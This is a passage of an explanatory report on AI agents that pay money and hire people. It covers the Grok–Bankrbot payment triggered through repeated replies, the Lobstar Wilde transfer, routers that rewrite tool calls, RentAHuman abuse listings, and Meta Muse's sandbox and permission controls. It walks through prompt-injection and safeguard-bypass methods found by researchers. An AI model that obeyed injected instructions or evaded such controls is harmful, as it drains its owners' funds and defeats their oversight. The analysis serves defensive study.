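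The order came from Grok's account, so checking the sender's user ID would not have helped here, though it would have caught the impostor in *Agents of Chaos*. Payment orders from an account that repeats strangers' words on request are unreliable, even if the software verifies the account.

Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok, but that a rewrite had left this block out. Bankr then added a stronger block and pointed owners to existing settings, including one that stops Bankrbot from acting on X replies.

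0xDeployer reported that 80% of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest, worth $31,000 to $40,000 by CryptoSlate's valuation. The attacker may have kept some of it as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

### Fourteen Bankr wallets

Two weeks later, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. Bankr's agent can buy, sell and swap tokens on text commands, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports that Bankr stopped all transactions, told the affected users to abandon their wallets and promised to repay all losses. The blockchain security company SlowMist puts the total loss at $440,000, an average of about $31,000 per wallet.

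The cause is much less certain than the loss. SlowMist's entry attributes the loss to prompt injection between Grok and Bankrbot, with Morse code as an example, but that explanation fits the 4 May incident better. An order from Grok's account would normally spend money from Grok's wallet, not from 14 other people's. SlowMist may have merged the two events, or it may know of another way to exploit the trust between the bots. MetaTrader also reports that Yu Xian mentioned prompt injection as part of the method, but as SlowMist's founder he is hardly an independent source.

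Bankr did not give a cause in its 19 May announcement. An agent could use the wallets, and the thief may have stolen the money through it, but someone with stolen keys or login details could also have emptied them without deceiving the agent.

### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, created an experimental trading agent called Lobstar Wilde. On 20 February, according to ForkLog, Pash gave it a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. It had its own X account. Strangers soon launched a meme token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent about 5% of the supply. COIN360 reports that the agent occasionally sent small tips to people it talked to.

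On 22 February, an X user asked an AI agent for 4 SOL, then worth about $310, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of LOBSTAR, 52.4 million tokens. It later posted that it had meant to send a few dollars.

Estimates of the loss vary because the token had few buyers. ForkLog values the transfer at about $250,000, while Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives $441,788. These values multiply the number of tokens by a recent price, but selling 5% of the supply at once would have driven the price down. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. The agent had received the tokens as a gift, and none of Pash's original $50,000 was in the transfer.

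BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) attributes the mistake to a decimal error, with the agent confusing 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, with 52.4 million. The arithmetic is plausible, since if 52,439 tokens were worth $310, a thousand times as many would be worth about $310,000, which is between the two published values. But it would be a strange coincidence if an error of exactly three decimal places produced the agent's whole balance.

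Pash's post-mortem offers a better explanation. According to Edge & Node's *the 450000 lesson no one asked for*, Pash reported that the agent's session had crashed and restarted, and that the agent had lost its memory of what was in its wallet. Without any memory of the gift, it could have sent everything as though it were a small amount. Edge & Node attributes the decimal error to the lost memory, so both explanations may be partly right.

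The post-mortem ruled out deliberate prompt injection, so this was a mistake rather than an attack. But a stranger had triggered a payment with a sad story, and a fraudster could have done the same on purpose. No software outside the model checked the amount against the request, so the only safeguard was something the agent had to remember, as with Summer Yue's deleted email.

### Routers that alter tool calls

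An agent's wallet can also be at risk from a router, a service that forwards the agent's prompts to model providers and passes back the replies, but doesn't appear in the agent's list of tools. Many developers use routers, which let them reach many models through one account, often at a lower price or from a country where the provider doesn't sell access. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router can read everything that passes through it, and that the agent can't tell whether a reply has been changed since the provider sent it.

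*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid AI routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. The researchers ran a coding agent through each router in a sealed-off environment and carried out every tool call it returned. They also gave the routers access to their own login details and a cryptocurrency key they owned.

- Nine routers, one paid and eight free, changed tool calls to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's software.
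- Seventeen routers led to someone using the planted login details for Amazon's cloud service.
- One router led to the theft of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from a researcher's wallet.

Crosley reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) that the stolen ether was worth less than $50 and that all 17 routers in the second group were free. Only one of the 28 paid routers in the sample was bad, but the sample is too small to show whether paying makes a user safer.

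A better model does not protect against this attack, because the router changes the tool call after the model has written it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites separate work by Luo and colleagues showing that an intermediary can rewrite even a well-behaved model's answer before the agent acts on it. If an agent can make payments, a router could in principle replace the seller's address with its own. Liu and colleagues looked for altered commands and software, so their study does not show how often routers tamper with payments.

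The finding that 2% of routers altered tool calls may not hold for routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it left out routers that companies run privately. The test may also have missed some malicious routers, since one behaved normally for the first 50 requests and another attacked only in certain sessions that ran without human approval. A router can also pass traffic to other routers that the user never chose.

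The researchers set up poorly protected routers to see who might be exposed, and other operators used them to relay their customers' traffic. That traffic included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of them, every tool call was approved automatically, so an altered command would have run without anyone seeing it first.

### What the AI tool did in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, roughly four times the previous record for a cryptocurrency theft. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, an attribution North Korea denies. Binance published its initial findings on 3 November, and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) describe how the attack unfolded.

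1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team searched for an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's job and colleagues.
2. In September, people posing as recruiters interviewed a different engineer and set a coding exercise. It contained malware, which infected the engineer's work computer.
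3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' computers. On one of them they found a credential for installing software on Binance's servers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script there, which reached the service that authorizes payments from Binance's wallets.

The AI tool helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to two others. They had entered the company without it, and they used stolen credentials and a script for the theft itself. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that no other step needed an AI model.

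Some news reports make AI's role look larger. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports that the first engineer downloaded a tampered AI tool, but the tampered program was the installer. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the attackers used the AI tool to control two engineers' "wallets", while The Block and Mynavi News both say it was the engineers' computers.

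Mynavi News notes that Binance has not explained which functions of the tool the attackers abused. The tool may have been an agent that could run commands on colleagues' machines, which would make this part of the attack similar to those on OpenClaw. But the attackers may have just found passwords in it, as they might have in any shared company software. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) adds that Binance's account does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft.

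There is also no sign that the tool had access to a wallet. Attackers already inside the company might have reached the two engineers another way, so there is no sound way to attribute a share of the $6.34 billion to the tool. Counting the whole sum as agent losses would raise the total from the three earlier incidents at least 5,000-fold, based on one poorly understood step.

### The $45 million claim

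Spark's *AI Wallets Under Attack* lists about $45.7 million in losses related to AI agents and cryptocurrency. Spark sells wallet technology that it presents as a solution. It attributes about $45 million of the losses to a January 2026 attack on AI trading agents at Step Finance and related platforms on Solana. According to Spark, attackers planted instructions in the agents' long-term memory, and the agents then transferred over 261,000 SOL.

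The article gives little reason to believe that agents were responsible. It says an unnamed investigation found shared access keys at 45.6% of the affected teams. That percentage requires at least 57 affected teams, but Spark names three platforms. The figure probably comes from a survey of something else. This theft should not count as an attack through an agent's memory without better evidence, although such an attack is possible in principle.

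Spark also misreports the router study. It says 26 routers were secretly altering tool calls, apparently by adding the nine that did so to the 17 linked to misuse of planted login details. It then lists a $500,000 theft through a router, although the only wallet drained in the study held less than $50. If the larger theft happened, it was a separate event and needs its own evidence.

Even the Grok entry, which is about a real incident, describes Grok as making the payment through its own wallet connection. CryptoSlate reported that Bankrbot made it. If so, a better filter on Grok would not stop Bankrbot from carrying out a stranger's instructions when another chatbot repeats them.

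Public incident databases can make experiments look like ordinary thefts. OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary, reports that the routers caused "real cryptocurrency theft". The theft was real, but the money belonged to researchers who had left it as bait to see whether anyone would take it. A count of database entries would treat that $50 experiment and the 14 emptied Bankr wallets as one incident each.

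### Why lost cryptocurrency is hard to get back

A bank approves a card payment within seconds, but the shop usually receives the money a day or more later. The customer can dispute the charge for weeks afterwards, and if the bank agrees, it takes the money back from the shop. A cryptocurrency transfer settles within seconds or minutes, with no bank between the two sides. Once a wallet has signed and sent the transfer, recovering the money depends on the other party, public pressure or the police, according to CryptoSlate.

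If an agent orders twelve kettles instead of one, an honest shop will probably refund the other eleven however the agent paid. The payment method matters most when the recipient is a thief or an anonymous stranger, who has no reason to return the money.

Final settlement makes each mistake cost more, although it doesn't make mistakes more frequent. If an agent sends $40 to the wrong person once in every 1,000 payments and the owner recovers none of it, the mistakes cost an average of 4 cents per payment. If the owner can recover 80% of the money, the average falls to 0.8 cents.

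The inability to reverse payments hardly matters for the tiny purchases typical of x402. Buyers are unlikely to dispute a two-cent article, and the card fees merchants pay partly cover the ability to reverse payments. It matters much more when the wallet's whole balance is at risk. Grok's wallet lost at least $150,000 in a single payment.

Speed also leaves little time to intervene. In the Binance theft, the attackers moved about 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes, according to Mynavi News. They had also given themselves standing authority over another wallet. Binance could not cancel that authority just by halting withdrawals, and it was not revoked until about four hours after the first of those transfers.

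Stablecoins are a partial exception, because their issuers can freeze tokens even after a theft. Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion linked to the Binance theft, and Circle, which issues USDC, froze more than $800 million, according to The Paypers' *Binance hit by USD 6.3 bln hack tied to North Korea*. By 3 November, Binance counted about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted. The thieves can't spend frozen money, but it has not yet been returned to its owner. Binance repaid its customers from its own funds.

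Thieves try to move stolen funds before issuers can freeze them. The Binance attackers converted $325 million of stablecoins into $285 million of ether in about 20 minutes, accepting prices up to 26% below the market on some trades, according to The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026). The tracing company TRM Labs found that the attackers had moved $2.4 billion "beyond any issuer's reach", according to Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Cyber Heist*.

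The owner of an agent that loses $300 can expect much less help than Binance received. The token issuer would have to learn of the loss, believe the owner and act before the recipient exchanged the tokens. The agent's provider may not cover the loss either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

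## RentAHuman and agents that hire people

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop. It opened in February 2026 and has more than 787,000 worker profiles, but its founder says people, rather than agents, post most of the jobs. An early study of 303 listings found requests for fake accounts and for stand-ins at job interviews, but no case of an attacker hijacking an agent to hire someone.

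### One job from posting to payment

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February after building it with AI in a day and a half, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. People post jobs through the website, and agents can also post them through an MCP server or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

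On RentAHuman, whoever posts a job sets the task, the place and the proof they want back, such as a photograph. People apply, and the poster chooses one or lets an agent choose. According to its homepage, the site holds the money in escrow until the poster has checked the proof and approved the work. In one harmless job, reported in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the artist Peter Weiler paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", although Weiler, not an AI, had hired them.

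An agent can hire someone itself by calling tools that search for workers by skill, location and price, and then book one. Minjae Kang of Toronto was the first person an agent hired this way, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI가 인간 고용하는 시대 열렸다…"클로드가 내 상사라면 이상적*, a summary of a WIRED profile. Kang's job was also to carry a sign saying that an AI was behind it.

At first, workers needed a cryptocurrency wallet to receive their pay, often in stablecoins. Only 13% of users had connected one by 7 February, according to ADN Radio's *¿Tu jefe es un Bot?* (2026). The site later added ordinary payments, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that it was settling by card and bank transfer in July.

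### What the 303 listings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. The listings' account codes showed that 204 came through the website, 47 through MCP and 52 through the API. The researchers call MCP and the API programmatic channels, and together they supplied 99 listings, or 33%.

Two coders independently judged whether each listing was relevant to security, and sorted those that were into six classes of abuse.

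| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create Gmail and Google Voice accounts for someone else |
| Standing in for another person | 4 | $60 an hour | Pose as a software engineer in interviews and daily meetings |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with 500 places on offer |
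| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with a code, using telecoms skills |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

Some of these listings were dangerous. One offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform, which Mehta and Deshkumar regard as recruitment for money laundering. The task in another was to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face.

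However, workers could do most of the abusive tasks from home, such as creating accounts, following strangers and joining exchanges. The researchers count only 14 listings that required someone on site, but they give this as 8.3% of the total, which would be 25 listings.

Human-run marketplaces have had the same trouble for years. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from 2011 and 2012 that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts. The share on RentAHuman was lower, so their study isn't evidence that agents made such requests more common. But software can now find, book and pay the worker without a person taking part in each hire.

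### Which of the study's numbers hold up

Agents may not have written all 99 programmatic listings. A person can post through the API with a short script, or tell an agent exactly what to post. One MCP account published 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which is good evidence of automation, but someone may have written all 20 beforehand. The count can also miss listings that agents wrote, because those posted by an agent controlling a browser would appear among the 204 website listings.

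The library calls came from the most automated operation in the sample. It posted at least seven listings and asked workers to submit answers to web addresses that its software would read. Some of those addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which would have sent workers to their own computers, so part of this system could not have worked and may have been an unfinished test.

The total number of abusive listings is unclear. The six classes add up to 35 (12% of the sample), but Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 (17%) when they test their screening rules. At least one of these listings looks innocent. An agent called Clawdia posted a listing for someone to meet a man in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink, and both coders marked it as relevant to security. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the full text, which shows that the man was the agent's user, David, and the drink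 was a Pepsi. The job paid $25, according to CzechCrunch's *Umělá inteligence si najímá lidi, jejími zaměstnanci chtějí být i Češi*.

The coders probably agreed less than reported. Mehta and Deshkumar give a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.86 for the first judgement, but they also report 24 disagreements. With that many among 303 listings, kappa cannot exceed about 0.84. Two coders who each mark most listings as harmless will often agree by chance, so if the count of 24 is right, the true kappa is probably between 0.6 and 0.7. Agreement at that level is still useful, but it leaves more doubt about borderline cases.

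The price in the abstract is also misleading. Mehta and Deshkumar write that all six kinds of abuse are for sale at a median of $25 per worker, but that is the median for every listing on the site except two joke listings. Thirty of the 35 abusive listings are in classes with a median of $13 or less, so abuse probably cost less than $25, apart from the few jobs that needed a skilled impostor or help with login codes.

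Another figure makes the marketplace look far busier than it was. The researchers write that 295 of the 303 listings (97.4%) were full or partly full, but their table shows 168 still open and 50 cancelled. Their breakdown suggests that they meant 295 filled places. One listing can recruit hundreds of people, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 places, so about 2.4% of places would have had a worker. A separate table in the study gives 0.8%. The study also gives two different totals for applications, 29,953 and 50,953.

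The homepage showed 12,049 "total bounties" on the same day, exactly the number of places in the sample. The site was probably counting places as jobs. If so, the 11,367 requests that ZDNet Korea reported in February may have come from only a few hundred listings.

Some posters may have got work without paying for it. One of the researchers applied for a job that required following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. Mehta and Deshkumar infer that posters were widely exploiting applicants, though a listing might also look like this if the poster gave up on the job or paid someone privately.

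The study's seven screening rules need testing on new listings. They include keywords for creating accounts, requests to continue on WhatsApp or Telegram, and low pay with many places. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the coders had already labelled as abuse. But the researchers wrote the rules after the labelling and tested them on the same listings, so they may have fitted the rules to abuse they had already seen. They also acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request to avoid being flagged. Even so, the rules easily caught the crudest listings, which the site had left up.

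### No hijacked agent, but an open path

Mehta and Deshkumar observed people using the programmatic channels for fraud. They also saw a few listings that an agent might have posted without its owner's approval, including seven software and design jobs from an account called "Cursor Agent", named after a coding tool. They list a third kind of attacker, an agent hijacked through prompt injection, as theoretical.

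An agent connected to RentAHuman can hire people, and an attacker could manipulate it through the profiles, applications and proof of completed work it reads. Anyone who creates a profile can put text in front of an agent that searches for workers. A planted instruction could tell the agent to choose a particular applicant, approve work that nobody did or post a new job.

Escrow offers little protection if the agent that hires the worker also approves the work. Requiring a person to confirm each hire and each release of money would help. This would be less of a burden than confirming two-cent web purchases, because hires are rarer and cost more.

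### Many workers, few agents

Workers joined RentAHuman much faster than agents did. In its first days, the site claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. By 11 February, it claimed almost 392,000 workers, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026).

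The growth has since almost stopped. JURIST put total sign-ups at 776,000 in July, and the RentAHuman homepage showed over 787,000 profiles in early December. If the two figures count the same thing, the site added about 11,000 people in roughly five months, after gaining more than 140,000 in two days of its first week. All these figures come from the company. The homepage doesn't give the number of active agents or completed jobs, which would be a much better measure of how often agents hire people.

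Reporters who tried the site early found little paid work. Reece Rogers of WIRED earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He offered his services for $5 an hour over two days, but no agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. The site was advertising over 470,000 people for hire at about that time, according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*.

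Even low-paid jobs drew many applicants. CzechCrunch reported that more than 7,500 people applied to film a hand waving for five seconds for $10. But a large pool of registered workers does not guarantee that one of them will turn up for a given job. Teletica reported that a $40 parcel collection in San Francisco remained undone for days.

The figures for October were similar. Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings and found that 676 (87%) were labelled "human" and 72 (9%) were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, according to Pérez Colomé. Nobody can check these labels from public data, and in February all 99 programmatic listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample had been labelled "human". But Liteplo also told Pérez Colomé that most listings came from people who run or use agents. About half of the jobs required a person to do something physical. iProfesional's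 *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), which relays the same reporting, adds that none of four registered workers had ever been hired by an AI.

The company may earn more from other businesses than from agents that run errands. *RentAHuman*, its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, describes a team of three that collects data for AI and robotics companies and supplies workers to an experimental laundromat managed by an AI. Liteplo claims the company reached $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks of launch, but the profile doesn't separate agents' spending from companies' spending.

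### Who is responsible when the worker does not know the purpose

A worker on RentAHuman sees one job and may not know what it is for. JURIST gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find out a person's daily routine. The agent asks one worker when the person leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and a third to note which car is outside yet another address. Each job looks harmless, and only the agent and its user see all the answers.

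English law has long dealt with people who carry out part of a crime without knowing it. In one old case that Krook describes, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. His wife was an "innocent agent", someone who is used to commit a crime but lacks the guilty knowledge it requires, so responsibility passed to the husband who used her.

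Krook argues that an AI agent can break this chain. Suppose a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and run its meetings. The workers may not know that the scheme is illegal. The user did not intend a crime, and the agent's developer did not foresee one. The agent planned everything, but no court can convict it because it is not a legal person, so nobody is guilty of the crime its victims suffered.

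To show how wide this gap is, Krook goes through five scenarios, each with a user, an agent, a developer and a worker. Of the 20 outcomes, the party is clearly liable in one, may be liable in ten and is not liable in nine. But only one party has to be guilty for someone to answer for a crime. The AI agent accounts for five of the nine outcomes with no liability, one in each scenario. Nobody expects a tool to stand trial, and the agent's lack of liability doesn't protect the person who used it.

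Existing law covers the most obvious cases. A user who tells an agent to arrange a crime is guilty whether or not the workers know about it, as Krook accepts. If an attacker hijacks a stranger's agent and uses it to hire someone, the attacker is in the husband's position, and the agent's owner and the worker are both innocent. In the remaining case, where the user has a lawful goal, a court could still find the user reckless or negligent for giving an agent money, a broad instruction and no supervision. ZDNet Korea reports that RentAHuman's terms make an agent's operator fully responsible for its actions, but a contract with the site cannot make anyone guilty of a crime.

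Krook answers that negligence depends on what the user could have foreseen, and an agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody predicted. This is a good argument while such incidents are rare. As they become better known, users will find it harder to say they could not have expected one, and Krook expects negligence law to cover more cases over time. The actual gap is therefore fairly narrow, mostly crimes by poorly supervised agents whose users meant no harm and had no reason to expect any.

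Finding the guilty person may be harder than deciding which offence was committed. A user can hide behind false accounts or run an open model that requires no account. The worker might then be the only person the police can identify, and Krook notes that this would give the police a strong incentive to pursue the worker.

Krook's proposed reforms could make that worse. They include strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for both users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. This is reasonable for users, who choose the agent, its instructions and its spending limit. Workers choose none of these, and on RentAHuman they could not tell from the label whether software had posted the job. Krook also discusses a duty to refuse plainly suspicious requests, which would suit workers better. Under that duty, a worker would have to refuse to impersonate an engineer but could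 still agree to phone a library.

### Delivery apps and robots

An agent can also get physical work done without RentAHuman, by ordering through its owner's account on a delivery or ride app. Krook writes that an agent could do the same on the freelance sites Fiverr and Upwork by messaging workers, filling in the forms and paying.

Delivery apps let an agent choose only an item and an address, and the company decides how to carry out the order. An agent can't use one to request a stand-in for a job interview, for example. Orders can also usually be traced to an account and a card. But a hijacked agent could still send goods to a thief's address at its owner's expense, and a courier with a sealed bag may know no more about the purpose of the job than a worker on RentAHuman does.

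Delivery apps are probably a more important way for agents to get everyday errands done. Their couriers are already working, while the parcel in San Francisco waited for days. Agents' use of these apps is also harder to monitor from outside, because an order an agent places through its owner's account looks much like one the owner placed.

Robots would remove the need for a worker, but a robot can fail at any step of an errand. A robot that succeeded at each step 80% of the time would finish a three-step errand only about half the time. A failed attempt in a kitchen or on a street could also hurt people or pets.

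Someone also has to buy the robot and put it where the job is, whereas RentAHuman lists people in over 100 countries. Public tools for robots and drones were still rare in the MCP data. But an attacker who took over an agent connected to a robot would not have to persuade or pay anyone.

A hired person can refuse, ask questions or go to the police. Kang told WIRED of hesitating for a long time before agreeing to carry a harmless sign, and Rogers held back from delivering the flowers even as messages kept arriving. This protects other people only when the job seems wrong to the worker, who has no reason to stop if it looks as ordinary as checking a library's opening hours.

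## Meta's Muse and limits enforced outside the model

Muse is a personal AI agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later it had more than 10 million users, who used it most often for shopping. Meta expects attackers to deceive Muse sometimes, so it relies on software outside the model to limit the damage. Researchers have found several ways past that software. Even when such limits work, they can't stop a harmful payment small enough to be allowed.

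### Ten million users in six weeks

Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, but Muse runs on Meta's computers and needs no technical setup. It can connect to email, calendars, payments, health data, shops and smart-home devices, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* adds that Muse can set up its own connection to any service with a public API. Muse can therefore reach more services than Meta's list of official connections shows.

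By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Muse was not yet available anywhere else. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* reports that the research company Sensor Tower estimated 10.9 million downloads. The two figures are consistent, although some people download the app without setting up an account, and others use Muse only on the web.

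Reports of the same investor call differ on how much these people spend. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, Meta's chief executive said purchases averaged $200. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that more than a quarter of users averaged over $200 per purchase. Neither gives the number of purchases. But if 3% of Muse's users had each made one $200 purchase, they would have spent $60 million, more than the $52.7 million that Hodge found in all x402 payments over 16 months.

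Muse had little direct competition in October. OpenAI launched a personal agent, Dots, a few weeks after Muse but offered it only to high-paying users. The Daily Upside reports that Apple's new Siri AI and Google's Gemini Spark still lacked many of Muse's abilities.

### How Meta limits the damage

According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta built Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, which is split into two parts. Muse works in a closed-off part called the runtime cell, with its harness, its tools and the user's working files. Passwords and safety software are in the other part. Even a program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only limited rights outside it.

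Muse can use a password without seeing it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the passwords and payment details a user shares go into secure storage, including passwords the user types into Muse's browser. An attacker who persuades Muse to reveal everything it knows should therefore not get the user's bank password.

A separate component called Sentinel controls everything Muse sends to the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Permissions can cover a single task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. For example, a user can let Muse read email but not send it. Muse asks before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but not before lower-risk tasks.

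### Buying a kettle with Muse

Muse can pay through Link, a payment service owned by Stripe. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how Link gives an agent a single-use card number. Meta's and Stripe's descriptions show what would happen if a user asked Muse to buy a kettle for under $40.

1. The user's app sends the request to the user's virtual machine.
2. The harness builds the prompt and sends it to the model. Separate safety models inspect the prompt and the reply for threats such as planted instructions.
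3. Muse looks at kettles in its browser. Sentinel checks each request that leaves the machine.
4. Muse picks a $35 kettle and asks Link for a way to pay, giving details of the purchase.
5. The user sees these details and approves the request.
6. Link issues a one-time card number, which it can restrict to that amount, currency and shop.
7. Muse fills in the shop's order form and Sentinel lets it through, perhaps after asking the user again. The purchase then appears in a record of everything Muse has done.

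Suppose one of the pages contained a hidden instruction to buy a $400 kettle from a dishonest seller. If the safety models missed it and Muse tried to buy the kettle, the user would still see the price and could refuse. A user who approved without looking would lose $400, but the seller couldn't charge the card again.

The same design would do little against a dishonest seller who asked for $35. The price would be within the user's limit, the card would work at that shop, and the user might have no reason to refuse. Link's protections for Muse purchases, which cover lost or damaged items and returns, might help the user recover the money.

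### What outsiders have found

Most of this description comes from Meta and Stripe. Outsiders have tested parts of the design, mainly through a programme that pays researchers up to $300,000 for reporting a flaw. Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings by 2 November, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*.

Some of the problems arose during Meta's internal trials. Employees gave Muse access to their inboxes and calendars in early 2026 and let it run unattended, which Sheasha admits "didn't always work out as planned". Meta also postponed an April release to make the product more secure. About four months before launch, a researcher found that a faulty login check exposed conversations and access tokens on employees' test machines. Meta paid the full $300,000 for that report. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape'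 Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta fixed another flaw just before launch, which could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases.

Two later findings, each worth $90,000, involved text that Muse reads. In one, a malicious web page imitated the messages of Muse's own browsing tool and got Muse to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked. This fits the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models identify who is speaking partly by style. In the other, specially formatted text got past a filter that hides one-time passcodes in the user's email. Meta reports that it now detects the original web page attack and 100 variations, but eWEEK notes that nobody outside the company has validated this.

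In November, security researchers at NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could be enough to get past both Sentinel and the protected password storage, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. The researchers did not reach any other user's machine. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published them, and there was no evidence that criminals had used them.

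These findings show that the software around a model can fail, not just the model itself. NebuSec's result is also some evidence that separate machines help, since the damage stayed with one user. The findings don't show how often an attack on Muse would succeed, because the researchers had time and a financial reason to keep looking.

Because every copy of Muse runs on Meta's servers, Meta can fix a flaw there for all users at once, while most exposed copies of OpenClaw were still running old software days after a fix came out. But a flaw in the systems that all Muse users share could affect millions of people, which no single badly configured copy of OpenClaw could do.

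### When the user presses "allow"

One reported attack on Muse required the user to ask Muse to process a link to a malicious page and then press "allow" on a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. The attacker could then have accessed the emails and files on that user's machine. Meta lowered its initial severity rating and made the warning more prominent.

Clearer warnings may not help much if people see too many of them. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a user who has just approved twenty ordinary requests is more likely to approve an attacker's request too.

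Meta's executives told Axios that they wanted to avoid this problem, so Muse doesn't ask users to approve every small action. But if Meta classifies a sensitive action as low-risk, the user never gets a chance to refuse it.

### One-time cards and spending caps

Stripe asks the user to approve each purchase, while the stablecoin issuer Circle lets owners set rules in advance for a cryptocurrency wallet.

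| | Stripe's Link wallet for agents | Circle's agent wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | The user's existing cards and bank accounts | USDC and EURC, a euro stablecoin |
| Limit on amount | Set for each purchase | Caps per transaction, day, week and month |
| Limit on recipient | Can restrict a card to one merchant | Optional lists of allowed or blocked addresses |
| Approval | The user approves each request | Software checks each payment against the rules |

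Stripe's method gives the user a chance to notice a strange purchase but would be impractical for thousands of two-cent payments. Circle's caps work without a person watching. Stripe plans to let users set spending limits and choose when an agent can pay without asking, which would make the two products more alike.

Circle caps spending at 100 USDC a month by default, so the owner of a wallet with $1,000 in USDC could lose at most a tenth of it in a month through payments that Circle checks. The caps count only USDC and EURC, so a similar cap would not have counted the DRB tokens taken from Grok's wallet or the LOBSTAR tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away. Circle also recommends an allowlist, a fixed list of the contracts (programs on a blockchain) that the agent may use.

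The allowlist has gaps too. A wallet can give another program an allowance, which is standing permission to take tokens from the wallet. Circle counts a new allowance against the cap, but a program that already has one can take tokens without going through Circle's checks.

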